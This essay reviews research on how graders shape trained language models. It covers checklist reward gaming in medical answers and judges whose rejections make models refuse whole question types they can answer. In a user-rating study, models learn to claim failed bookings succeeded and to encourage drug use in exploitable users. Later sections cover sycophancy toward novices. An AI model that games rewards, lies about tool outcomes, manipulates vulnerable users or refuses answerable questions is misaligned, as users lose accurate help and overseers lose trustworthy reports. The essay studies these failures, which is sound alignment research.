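*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces part of this loss to how the reward combines items. When every item earns its own points, an answer can leave out the most important advice and make up the points with easier items. The researchers tested for this incentive before training by editing a model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. Rephrasing an answer changed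 the reward by about one point.

They then trained a four-billion-parameter model and had a model judge score it in two ways. Coverage is the share of points earned on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether an answer states clearly that the patient needs emergency care.

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
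|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the items | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of the items, with half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same items in groups, with credit only for complete groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same items, with one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When a user wrote that their baby had a fever, the model trained on the sum replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of the loss, so length alone doesn't explain it.

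Grouping the checklist items without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and using a single overall score recovered slightly more, so adding up the items causes part of the loss. Most of the loss remained under every checklist reward, including the researchers' own method, which rewrites each group and adds a condition that cancels the group's credit. That method reached 36.8, far below the untrained model. It still sums the group scores, so extra material can still raise the total.

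With summed items, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. These differences don't show that the judge knew least about medicine, because the researchers trained a separate model for each field and the checklists rewarded different things. In medicine, naming an item without discussing it earned about a third as much credit as adding substance, while in science and writing it earned no detectable credit.

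In science, even the direction of the change is uncertain. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that when two model judges compared pairs of answers without a checklist, one preferred the untrained model's answers in about 1% of pairs and the other in about 90%.

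## When a judge's doubt about one kind of question spreads

Most of the experiments with model judges and checklists trained each model on a single kind of task or used a separate model for each field. They therefore could not show whether a judge that is weak on one kind of question harms only the model's answers to that kind. Yue and Vance (2026) tested this in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* by training models on a mixture of factual questions and then checking which questions the models had stopped answering.

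### The task and the graders

The two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, answered short questions from memory or said "I don't know". An answer scored 1 if the grader accepted it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" always scored 0.5. Answering therefore scored higher on average only when the grader was more likely than not to accept the answer. Each of the 814 runs used 750 training questions from one of three public datasets and tested the model on about 750 others.

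The graders included an answer key, five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters that did not see the correct answer, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge. The open judges gave each answer a probability of being correct, and Yue and Vance set the threshold for accepting it. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the judge they used most, Qwen3.5-9B, accepted so many wrong answers that the models being trained learned to answer nearly everything, so they also tried higher thresholds. At the strictest threshold, a judge accepted only 35% of the answers the model gave before training. At a less strict one, it accepted as many as the answer key did.

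On PopQA, the dataset behind the main results, 83% of Llama's answers were right before training. A grader that accepts only 35% of all the answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones (1 − 0.35 ÷ 0.83), however much it knows. Its knowledge can still affect which right answers it rejects.

### Wrong answers stay on their own questions

On training questions, a judge accepted its own model's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than the other judges did, but on new questions the difference was 3 points. The models had learned which mistakes their judge would accept, but what they learned applied almost entirely to the questions they had trained on.

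The result was even clearer with an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of all possible wrong answers, which left no pattern to learn. After training, the grader accepted 83 to 85% of the models' wrong answers to training questions, but only 35 to 36% of their wrong answers to new questions, as chance predicts. The models needed repetition to memorise the accepted answers, since the effect grew each time they returned to a question, while extra training steps without extra repeats added almost nothing.

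The 3-point figure leaves out mistakes the judges share, because it compares each judge with the others. When Yue and Vance instead compared the judges with graders that made random errors, 26% of the effect carried over to new questions, up from 9%. The form of the answer and the kind of question explained half to two thirds of this shared part.

A grader's knowledge hardly transferred to new questions either. Models trained with the answer key or with Sonnet chose which new questions to answer about as well as the untrained model did when it answered each question 32 times and abstained where its answers disagreed most. Knowledgeable graders added about one corrected answer per hundred questions.

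Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, found the same for choosing when to abstain. About 84% of the answers a trained model withheld would have been wrong, compared with 85% when a separate program withheld the untrained model's least consistent answers. But their training produced about five more right answers per hundred answered questions. The gain may have been smaller in Yue and Vance's runs because a penalty kept their models close to the starting point.

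### Eleven rejected capitals

Of the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 were about the capital of a state that no longer exists, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 correctly, but at the strictest setting the Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. It rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a 96% chance of being correct, below the threshold of about 98%.

Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama correctly named 187 of the former-state capitals and all 65 present-day ones. The last two columns of the table show how many of these it refused to give after training.

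| Grader used to train Llama | Wrong answers per 100 new questions | "I don't know" per 100 new questions | Known former-state capitals refused | Known present-day capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 11 | 10 | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, usual threshold | 18 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, accepting as many answers as the key | 6 | 26 | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen judge, strictest | under 1 | 61 | 98% | 1% |
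| Majority of five judges, strictest | under 1 | 65 | 95% | 4% |
| Llama's own vote | 7 | 20 | 11% | 0% |

Part of the loss at the strictest setting came from strictness alone. When Yue and Vance trained Llama with an answer key that rejected right answers at random, and matched the overall rate of "I don't know", Llama refused 54% of the former-state capitals. At the milder setting, random rejections led to a loss of only 5%, so the judge's choice of what to reject caused most of the 42% loss. But the 42% is an average of five runs that ranged from 10% to 68%, and Llama lost only 3% and 7% with two of the other three judges tested at this setting.

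To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance replaced the Mistral judge with a fixed list of its rejections at the strictest setting, then changed only the verdicts on the 12 former-state answers.

| Former-state answers rejected in training | Llama refuses | Qwen model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 12 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 of 12 | 85% | 41% |
| 8 of 12 | 91% | 81% |
| 12 of 12 | 97% | 76% |

Rejecting all 12 answers instead of none in a copy of the Qwen judge's verdicts at the milder setting raised Llama's refusal rate from 5% to 90%. Each average comes from only two or three runs, but this is strong evidence that a few verdicts on one kind of question can determine how a model treats all questions of that kind.

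The grader's verdicts on other capitals also affected what Llama learned. One fixed list rejected 8 of the 12 answers about former states and 66% of Llama's other correct answers about capitals. Llama then refused most questions about both kinds of capital. It learned to treat former states differently only when the grader rejected answers about their capitals and accepted most answers about other capitals.

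### Why a few rejections become a rule

The reward explains much of this. If a grader accepts one in 12 right answers to a recognisable kind of question, answering earns about 0.08 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0.5. Rejecting even four of the 12 right answers may be enough to make "I don't know" earn more. If the grader also rejects the answers to the five questions Llama got wrong, it accepts 8 of 17, or 47%, which is just below the break-even point of 50%.

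Break-even points also turn differences of degree into nearly all-or-nothing rules. At the strictest setting, the OLMo judge would have rejected 84% of the former-state capitals that Llama knew, but only 46% of the present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% of the former-state capitals, including most of those the judge would have accepted, and 5% of the present-day ones.

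But this calculation is only a rough guide. At the milder setting, the Mistral and OLMo judges each rejected 5 of the 12 answers, yet Llama later refused 38% of the capitals with one judge and 7% with the other. Yue and Vance's version of the calculation also failed to explain the differences between judges.

Wrongful rejections did much less harm in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* because the models there could change the form of their answers. One learned to answer in Chinese when the grader rejected everything in English. Yue and Vance's models couldn't avoid rejection this way because their judge doubted the subject of the question. They also earned half a point for "I don't know", so they learned to stop answering.

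### The knowledge is still there

Yue and Vance also blocked "I don't know" and similar phrases to make the trained models answer. Llama, trained with the strict Qwen judge, then gave the right capital in 94% of the cases it had refused. With all four strict judges together, the figures were 95% for Llama and 90% for the Qwen model, and most of these answers were the same as before training.

A model can lose knowledge in training when right answers are rejected across every kind of question. On a second dataset, NQ-open, grading against the answer key rejected more than a third of right answers because their wording did not match the key's. Four of the six Qwen models trained with this grading ended up saying "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, those four were right 4% of the time, compared with 26% for the untrained model.

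### Why overall scores hid the loss

Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions were about former-state capitals that Llama could name, so refusing all 11 would lower its accuracy by just 1.5 percentage points. The overall rate of "I don't know" was also a poor warning. With the fixed list at the milder setting, that rate was between 6% and 8% whether Llama still named these capitals or failed to name nearly all of them.

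The strict judges also had more effect on which questions their models refused than on how many. Across all three datasets, their models refused 25.5 known answers per 100 new questions, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections and the same overall abstention. They refused more on the kinds of question their judge accepted least and less on other kinds. Someone who monitored only accuracy and abstention would have thought the two groups of models were equally cautious.

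### Five judges and one vote

A majority vote of five judges told right answers from wrong ones better than any of the five did alone. But at the same strictness, it still rejected 10 of Llama's 12 former-state answers, and Llama lost 95% of the capitals. On PopQA, when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three judges in the comparison also rejected it 76 to 88% of the time. A more lenient majority vote would have rejected only four of the 12 former-state answers, but Yue and Vance did not train any models with it.

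Using disagreement between judges as a warning would not solve this either. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) used two judges to train a model on medical questions. Averaging the judges' scores did not beat using the better judge alone, but ignoring the roughly 5% of answers on which they disagreed most beat it by 0.8 points out of 100. But that method removes only mistakes that one judge makes and the other doesn't, and the judges in Yue and Vance's experiment mostly agreed in rejecting former-state capitals.

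The model's own majority vote did better. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". Llama had answered "Rome" all 32 times for the Roman Empire, so "Rome" became the key. The vote rejected none of Llama's 12 answers about former states and one of the Qwen model's. Llama refused to answer for 11% of the capitals it knew, and the Qwen model for 9%.

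Across six combinations of model and dataset, models trained on their own votes scored on average only 0.2 points out of 100 below those trained with the answer key. But training on votes also reinforces any mistake the model makes consistently. On TriviaQA, the Qwen model's answers with 20 to 25 of 32 votes were right only 47% of the time, and training on them left it 3.4 points below the version trained with the answer key. Requiring 27 votes fixed this, but choosing that threshold requires some questions with known answers. Requiring all 32 votes to agree removed 59% of the former-state capitals from Llama's training data, so the model's own uncertainty can also remove much of a category if the threshold is too strict.

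The majority vote also has to stay fixed during training. In an experiment in *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the majority came from the model's latest answers. The model ended up answering "1" to nearly every problem, and accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward kept rising.

### Beyond former states

The models also refused many questions of a second kind, those of the form "In what country is X?". In training, the strict judges had rejected 62% of Llama's confident right answers to these questions. Llama models trained with these judges then refused 83% of new questions of this kind that Llama had answered correctly in at least 31 of 32 samples, compared with 42% after random rejections and 3% with the answer key. For Qwen, the figures were 52%, 27% and 4%. At the milder setting, however, Llama refused no more of these questions than it did after random rejections.

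The first category was also wider than former states. In an earlier test, the models stopped giving the correct capital for many little-known places that still exist, so they seem to have learned to avoid any capital that does not belong to a familiar country. That resembles a gap in expertise more than a distinction between past and present would.

Yue and Vance put the TriviaQA questions to the Qwen judge directly. It knew the answer to 67 to 81% of the questions on which it had rejected a right answer, and to 93 to 96% of those on which it had accepted one. Lack of knowledge made rejection more likely, but most rejections came from slight uncertainty combined with a very high threshold for accepting an answer. A human non-specialist who rejects anything they aren't sure of might have the same effect.

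The evidence covers two kinds of question from one dataset, and most averages come from two to six runs. Three smaller models showed the same pattern more weakly. Without the penalty for drifting from the starting model, two Llama models trained with a lenient judge lost about half their accuracy, so the finding that models keep their knowledge may not apply to heavier training.

### Refusals and false answers

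This result shows both concentration and migration if refusing a known answer counts as a failure, because failures rose sharply on one kind of question and hardly at all on its neighbour. It shows neither if only false answers count, since Llama gave fewer than one wrong answer per 100 new questions with the strictest judge. The experiment therefore supports the idea that a judge's weakness on one kind of question leads the model to fail on that kind, but users can see these failures because they are refusals.

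False answers might spread in the same way if a judge were too lenient about a recognisable kind of question. On NQ-open, models were more willing to answer new questions on which only their own judge would have accepted their mistake. A direct test found no clear difference between how far wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances spread. How far they spread depended on whether the model could recognise a pattern.

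### Longer answers

Style is one such pattern, since a model can apply it to any question. When Yue and Vance rewarded long wrong answers, the models gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A change in style can also be useful. After the OLMo judge led Llama to answer NQ-open questions in full sentences, Llama correctly answered about a third of the questions it had previously got wrong. Habits can also spread to other subjects. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), several models that had learned to favour option A on mathematics questions also chose it more often on unrelated questions.

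Longer answers also allow a model to avoid a topic without saying "I don't know". In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) describe a model trained with a reward for accurate and detailed answers. When they asked it who Leon Wildes was, it called him an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. Counting false statements would not reveal this evasion.

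Graders of long answers also wrongly reject many claims. For *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two people checked the verdicts of a program that compares each claim with search results. Where the two people agreed, the program was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. It treats a true claim as false if the search finds no support, which probably happens more often with obscure subjects. A model trained on the program's verdicts might learn to leave such claims out.

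Nobody has shown that a judge's doubt about one kind of question would spread. Yue and Vance tried to extend their experiment to harmless and harmful open-ended requests, but the two judges' rejections of answers to harmless requests did not cluster in any of the ten categories. They trained no models because the judges had no category-specific weakness to pass on.

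## Users as graders: do novices get worse answers?

The judges in Yue and Vance's experiment doubted one kind of question, and the models they trained stopped answering it for every user. When users do the grading, the weakness depends on the user rather than the subject. If a model could tell from a conversation that the user knew little about medicine, it could learn to give that user worse answers and still answer a doctor well. A count of errors by field would not show this, because the same question would get a good answer for one user and a bad answer for the other.

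Suppose a pharmacist and a layperson both ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together. Three separate things could go wrong for the layperson:

- The model gives the layperson a less accurate answer.
- Both users say that they think the combination is safe, when it isn't, and the model agrees with the layperson more readily.
- The model gives both users the same wrong answer, and only the pharmacist notices.

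The third problem comes from the user, not the model. But if developers train the model on users' ratings, this problem could cause the other two, because laypeople would rate a wrong answer higher than pharmacists would.

### Learning which users to exploit

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model can learn from ratings to treat users differently. They trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, collecting new conversations after each round. Other language models simulated the users, writing their messages and giving the ratings.

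In the four settings, simulated users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs; asked for help with a booking; asked whether to try something harmful for the first time; or asked about politics. At first, every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour. Within a few rounds, the therapy chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned harmful behaviour.

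In the booking setting, the users who graded the chatbot saw only its messages, not what it did. The booking tool always failed, and users tended to give a thumbs-down if the chatbot admitted the failure, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through. When Williams and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the model stopped lying about bookings and instead learned to talk users out of them, for example by questioning a trip to New York because of the weather.

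In the therapy setting, they then made only some of the users exploitable. Even when these were just 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Such a small share is enough because a model that can recognise these users gets the most reward by exploiting them and behaving well with the rest. Yue and Vance's questions about former states were about as rare, and their models also learned a separate rule for those questions.

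Standard tests often failed to detect the change. Scores on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test often stayed about the same even when every user had rewarded bad behaviour, and they did not differ from the original model's when only 2% of users were exploitable. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the data.

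The experiment did not involve novices. The exploitable users had backgrounds implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the others were described as independent. Either kind of user could know a lot or a little about drugs. Williams and colleagues report that the exact cue did not matter, and that the model still targeted these users when it was not told they were gullible. Signs of inexperience might therefore work as a cue too. But the model would learn to use them only if novices rewarded wrong answers more than experts do. In this experiment, the researchers built the difference in ratings between the two groups into the simulation.

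Williams and colleagues also explain why a model can target users more easily than paid graders. A model normally has no information about the paid grader who will score its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that graders share on average. But users reveal something about themselves with every message, as do paid graders who hold their own conversations with the model.

User ratings were also one of the rewards used to train the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, whereas they were the only reward in Williams and colleagues' main runs. The flattery was obvious enough that OpenAI acted within days. A model that flattered only one user in fifty would probably have been much harder to catch. The episode is good evidence that user ratings can make a whole model more agreeable, but not that novices get worse answers than experts.

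### Are answers to novices less accurate?

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues told the model that the user was either very educated or very uneducated, then asked it questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They called it "sandbagging" when a model endorsed more misconceptions for users who seemed uneducated. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, point out that the study did not report how the models did with no description of the user. Without that baseline, a gap could mean that uneducated users got worse answers than usual or that educated users got better ones.

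Poole-Dayan and colleagues included the baseline and tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. They put a short user biography before each of 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 school science questions. One biography described a neuroscientist from Boston, and another described a man from a Russian village who wrote in broken English. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native English speaker.

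These biographies differed in much more than education, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues wrote pairs for a further test that had the same hobbies and very similar wording and differed only in level of education. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| | No biography | American, more educated | American, less educated | Iranian, more educated | Iranian, less educated |
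|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, science | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, science | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3, science | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

None of GPT-4's differences was significant. Llama did much worse on science with any user biography, and it answered the less educated American better than the more educated one. Only Claude was consistently less accurate for less educated users, but its accuracy on science questions fell by about two points for the less educated American and 25 for the less educated Iranian, so education mattered far more in combination with nationality.

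Refusals also count as incorrect answers in these percentages. Across all the experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% without a biography. It told a Russian villager that it wasn't comfortable discussing bombs and suggested talking about fishing, although it answered the same question when there was no biography. Part of Claude's lower accuracy therefore comes from refusals, which users can see, rather than false answers they might believe.

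Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer two explanations. The training text may contain prejudice against such users, or human raters with little expertise may have rewarded answers that matched their own beliefs. In the second case, weak graders would have caused the errors, but the researchers did not compare any model before and after training on ratings. Some of Claude's replies suggest a third explanation, that the model imitates the user. When a villager asked how to beat inflation, Claude replied in broken English that people in "my village" did not worry about such complicated matters. A model that imitates the user will probably also make the user's mistakes, and it could learn to do so from ordinary text, without any grader.

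All three models are long out of date, and real users rarely begin by giving their biography. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) examines whether models react to what users state about themselves or to their dialect, a question the original design left open. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), which adapts the design to questions from a support forum for people with eating disorders, describes the evidence on how reliably models interpret subtle signs of identity as mixed. It cites earlier work in which the size and even the direction of the measured bias depended on whether the cue was a name or an explicit label. Results from one kind of cue may therefore not apply to another.

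Chatbots that remember past conversations have more information about their users. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), small language models played users who learned facts by talking to a second model. The study excluded every question the small model could already answer, so each simulated user was a novice on the questions that remained. Users were 10.5% less accurate on average when the teaching model had their personal history than when it did not. This is evidence that personalisation can harm learners, but the study included no knowledgeable users, so it can't show whether learners are harmed more than experts.

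### Do models agree with novices more?

Novices can get worse answers even from a model that treats everyone alike, because they are more likely to suggest something false. Arvin (2025, *Check My Work?*) put 14,042 multiple-choice questions to five OpenAI models, sometimes adding a student's guess, phrased as "Is it …?" or as a choice between two options. GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, answered 68% of the questions correctly when the student made no guess. Mentioning a wrong answer lowered its accuracy by up to 15 percentage points, and mentioning the right one raised it by about as much.

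Suppose one student guesses right 80% of the time and another 30%. If a right guess raises the model's accuracy by the full 15 points and a wrong guess lowers it by the same amount, the first student gets a correct answer 77% of the time and the second 62%. With GPT-4o, where right and wrong guesses led to accuracies only about eight points apart, the gap between the students would be four points. Novices can therefore get more wrong answers even when the model can't tell which users are novices, so a gap in accuracy alone doesn't show that a model has learned to treat them differently.

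Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested directly whether models treat users differently depending on their stated expertise. They gave seven open models, most with around seven billion parameters, questions in which the user claimed that a randomly chosen wrong option was right. The models picked the user's option 64% of the time on average. In other versions, the user also claimed to be at a beginner, intermediate or advanced level in the subject, up to that of a recognised authority.

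Wang and colleagues conclude that this hardly mattered, with a difference of at most 4.4 percentage points for any model. However, their results table shows differences of 4.5 points for Qwen2.5 and 7.2 for Pythia. The differences also varied in direction. Three models agreed with beginners about three points more often than with advanced users, and Pythia agreed with beginners seven points less often. For three other models, the two rates were within one point of each other.

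Expertise had little effect when users claimed it for themselves, but it mattered more when the prompt attributed the wrong answer to someone else. Qwen2.5 followed the wrong answer 34% of the time when it was attributed to an expert and 23% when it was attributed to a beginner. For Llama 3.1, the rates were 35% and 24%. At least some of these models therefore responded to expertise, which is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' explanation that models do not represent it internally.

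In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) found a similar sensitivity to sources in much stronger models. They took questions that Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 had answered correctly, then added a sentence endorsing a plausible wrong answer. The models followed the user more often than they followed a friend of the user, but they followed experts, textbooks and lookup tools far more often than either. They also followed a source more when its stated accuracy was higher (20%, 50% or 90%). When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source.

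Shapira and colleagues argue that much of what people call sycophancy is an excess of a useful habit. Models should revise their answers when they receive new information, but they give too much weight to users' unsupported opinions. If so, one would expect models to agree less with users who say they are beginners, which would give novices some protection. Shapira and colleagues did not vary the user's expertise, and in Wang and colleagues' study most models gave beginners no such protection.

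They also tested whether the models were trying to please an audience. They told the models either that the user would see the answer and could reply, or that only an independent grader would see it and would check the facts. The user's false belief shifted the answers by a similar amount in both cases. Separate checks confirmed that the models could identify who would see the answer and use that information when it was relevant.

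This makes it unlikely that the models' agreement depends on working out who is watching, but it explains little about why they agree so readily. Training on users' ratings could have rewarded agreement so often that the models also agree in private. Approval is not the only possible cause, though, since Falcon 7B, a base model never trained on human ratings, agreed with around 90% of the false claims in Wang and colleagues' tests.

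Making a model less deferential to users can also make it less likely to accept reliable corrections. In a test where half of the suggestions were right, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus would be safer for a novice with a misconception, but it would also be less likely to accept a correction from a textbook. Shapira and colleagues found the same link inside two small open models, where switching off 1,000 weights that supported agreement with users also made the models less likely to accept correct information from reliable sources.

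Personal advice may work differently from factual questions. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students, who sent an average of 90 queries each. Giving a model a profile of the student increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 mini, but had no significant effect on GPT-5.1. Some models also became more agreeable after invented conversations with nothing about a real user, so part of the effect may come from the length of the conversation alone.

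In a study by Jain and colleagues, two models wrote explanations of political topics. The explanations leaned further towards a student's views only when the model could infer those views correctly. GPT-4.1 mini inferred them at least roughly correctly for 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 for 45%. The study did not compare novices with experts, but a model that adapted to novices would face the same limit, since it would first have to recognise them.

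### Do novices notice fewer errors?

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to fix. The students knew the basics of machine learning but were not experts. Each worked with two chatbots based on GPT-4.1. One was instructed to support whatever the student believed, and the other corrected misconceptions. On average, students achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% gain was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

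The students nevertheless rated the two chatbots as about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Seventeen of the 24 did not notice the sycophancy. Many of those who sensed a difference attributed it to how they had phrased their questions.

If a developer had used the helpfulness ratings as a reward, training would have barely favored the corrective chatbot. But the students rated that chatbot significantly higher for suggesting alternative ideas, and they believed their program had improved more with it. So asking novices about the result of their work may be more informative than asking what they think of the chatbot. Laypeople's ratings of medical answers similarly depended on which quality they were rating.

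Novices can also give a chatbot low ratings for being right. One student was convinced that a program was not overfitting (learning its training examples too closely to cope with new ones). When the corrective chatbot explained that it was, the student ignored the advice and later rated the chatbot as unreliable because of it. Ratings like this lower the true-positive rate, while the students' failure to notice false agreement raises the false-positive rate.

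Bo and colleagues had no expert group, so their experiment can't show that experts would have noticed more. Knowledge of machine learning did not predict which students spotted the sycophancy, but the students were too similar for this to be strong evidence. The instructions also made one chatbot unusually agreeable, and the researchers encouraged students to state their own theories, which gave that chatbot more false beliefs to agree with.

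People can miss a model's errors without trusting everything it says. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 83% of the novices who worked with language models tried to verify the models' output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Yet on many of the tests, they did worse than the models alone. The study suggests this may be partly because they made poor decisions about when to rely on the models. Some may have rejected correct answers they could not confirm.

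Novices have fewer errors to miss when they use better models. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tested models released between January 2025 and February 2026 on university assignments. More capable models made fewer mistakes on the medium and hard questions about game theory, but some risk of misleading students remained. A drop in mistakes also does not make students better at recognising those that remain.

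People may also prefer the less accurate chatbot for reasons unrelated to their expertise. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on TruthfulQA with different instructions while a user repeatedly pressed it to accept another answer. By the end, 82% of its answers were correct when it was told to put accuracy first, 60% when it had no special instructions, and 9% when it was told to put agreement first. Without this pressure, the three versions did about equally well on a general knowledge test.

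In a separate experiment, 200 people each talked with one of the versions about policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard. On a five-point scale, the accurate version scored 3.66 for respect and the most agreeable one scored 4.47. The accurate version also scored significantly lower for satisfaction than every other version. The ratings of the ordinary version and the most agreeable one did not differ significantly.

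Using such ratings as a reward would push a model away from the accurate version and do little to stop its fall from 60% to 9%. But the policy questions had no correct answers, so participants were not choosing falsehood over truth. They may have disliked the accurate version's tone more than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain could not separate the two, and they did not divide participants by expertise. Experts might dislike being contradicted just as much, in which case replacing novices with experts would not remove this bias.

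### Where the evidence conflicts

The best-supported claim is that novices miss many errors. Most of the evidence comes from studies without an expert group, but Shekar and colleagues' medical study included physicians for comparison, and its laypeople accepted most of the inaccurate answers. The evidence that novices get less accurate answers is weaker and older. In the one test that isolated the effect of education, only one of three models was consistently less accurate for less educated users.

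Results conflict on how a user's expertise affects whether models agree with that user. Models follow reliable sources more than unreliable ones, which should make them less likely to agree with novices, but a user's own claim to expertise has small effects that vary by model. The conflict may come partly from differences between the tests. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' tests, users offered no answer, so the models had only a stereotype to react to. Wang and colleagues' users always named a wrong option, which may have outweighed everything else in the prompt.

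Model errors may shift towards novices, but none of these studies tested this directly. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to single out a small group whose ratings are easy to exploit. A direct test would train one model on ratings from real novices and another on ratings from real experts, then compare the answers each gives to both groups.

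## Error rates by field in current models

If graders' lack of expertise leads to model errors, the finished model should make more mistakes in the fields graders know least. Measured error rates do differ widely between fields, but they would probably differ even if graders had no influence, because the fields graders know least also tend to be difficult and thinly covered in training text.

### Invented references

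Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields and looked up the resulting 69,557 citations in three scholarly databases. The share that counted as fabricated was 26.6% in language processing and AI, 39.4% in biomedical research, 41.8% in climate and environmental science, and 50.1% in structural engineering.

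This order fits the weak-grader hypothesis if the people who train language models know AI research best. Naser's simpler explanation is that AI researchers put many papers and blog posts online for free, while structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals with fewer readers. Models would then invent more references in fields where they have less training text, regardless of who graded the models.

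A shortage of training text could also explain differences within a field. All ten models fabricated a larger share of references when the prompt asked for recent ones than when it asked for foundational ones, and the overall gap was 19 percentage points. Far fewer documents mention a recent paper than a foundational one, and the recent paper may have appeared after the model's training text ends. Naser also cites Linardon and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depression but 28 to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

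Graders' lack of expertise is a less convincing explanation, because anyone can check whether a paper exists by searching for its title, and this is as easy in engineering as in AI. Still, a grader who doesn't search may be more suspicious of an invented paper in a field whose literature they know.

The reported rates overstate fabrication because Naser counted a reference as real only if its title, authors and year closely matched a database entry. More than half of the supposed fabrications (58.3%) were near matches, and in a check of 75 near matches, 71 turned out to be genuine. Counting near matches as real lowers the overall rate from 42% to 17%. The gaps between fields might also be smaller than reported, because one of the three databases is especially useful for computer science and biomedicine, which had the lowest rates, and genuine engineering papers may have been harder to find.

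Error rates varied more by model than by field. They ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5 mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did worse than its predecessor.

### When models can look things up

If models make more mistakes in some fields because they lack the facts, letting them search the web should narrow the gaps between fields. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested this with conversations about law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. The models had to cite a source for each factual claim, and a model judge then searched for and read the sources. A claim counted as an error if its source did not exist or did not support it, so some of the errors may be true statements with bad citations.

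| Errors (%) | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
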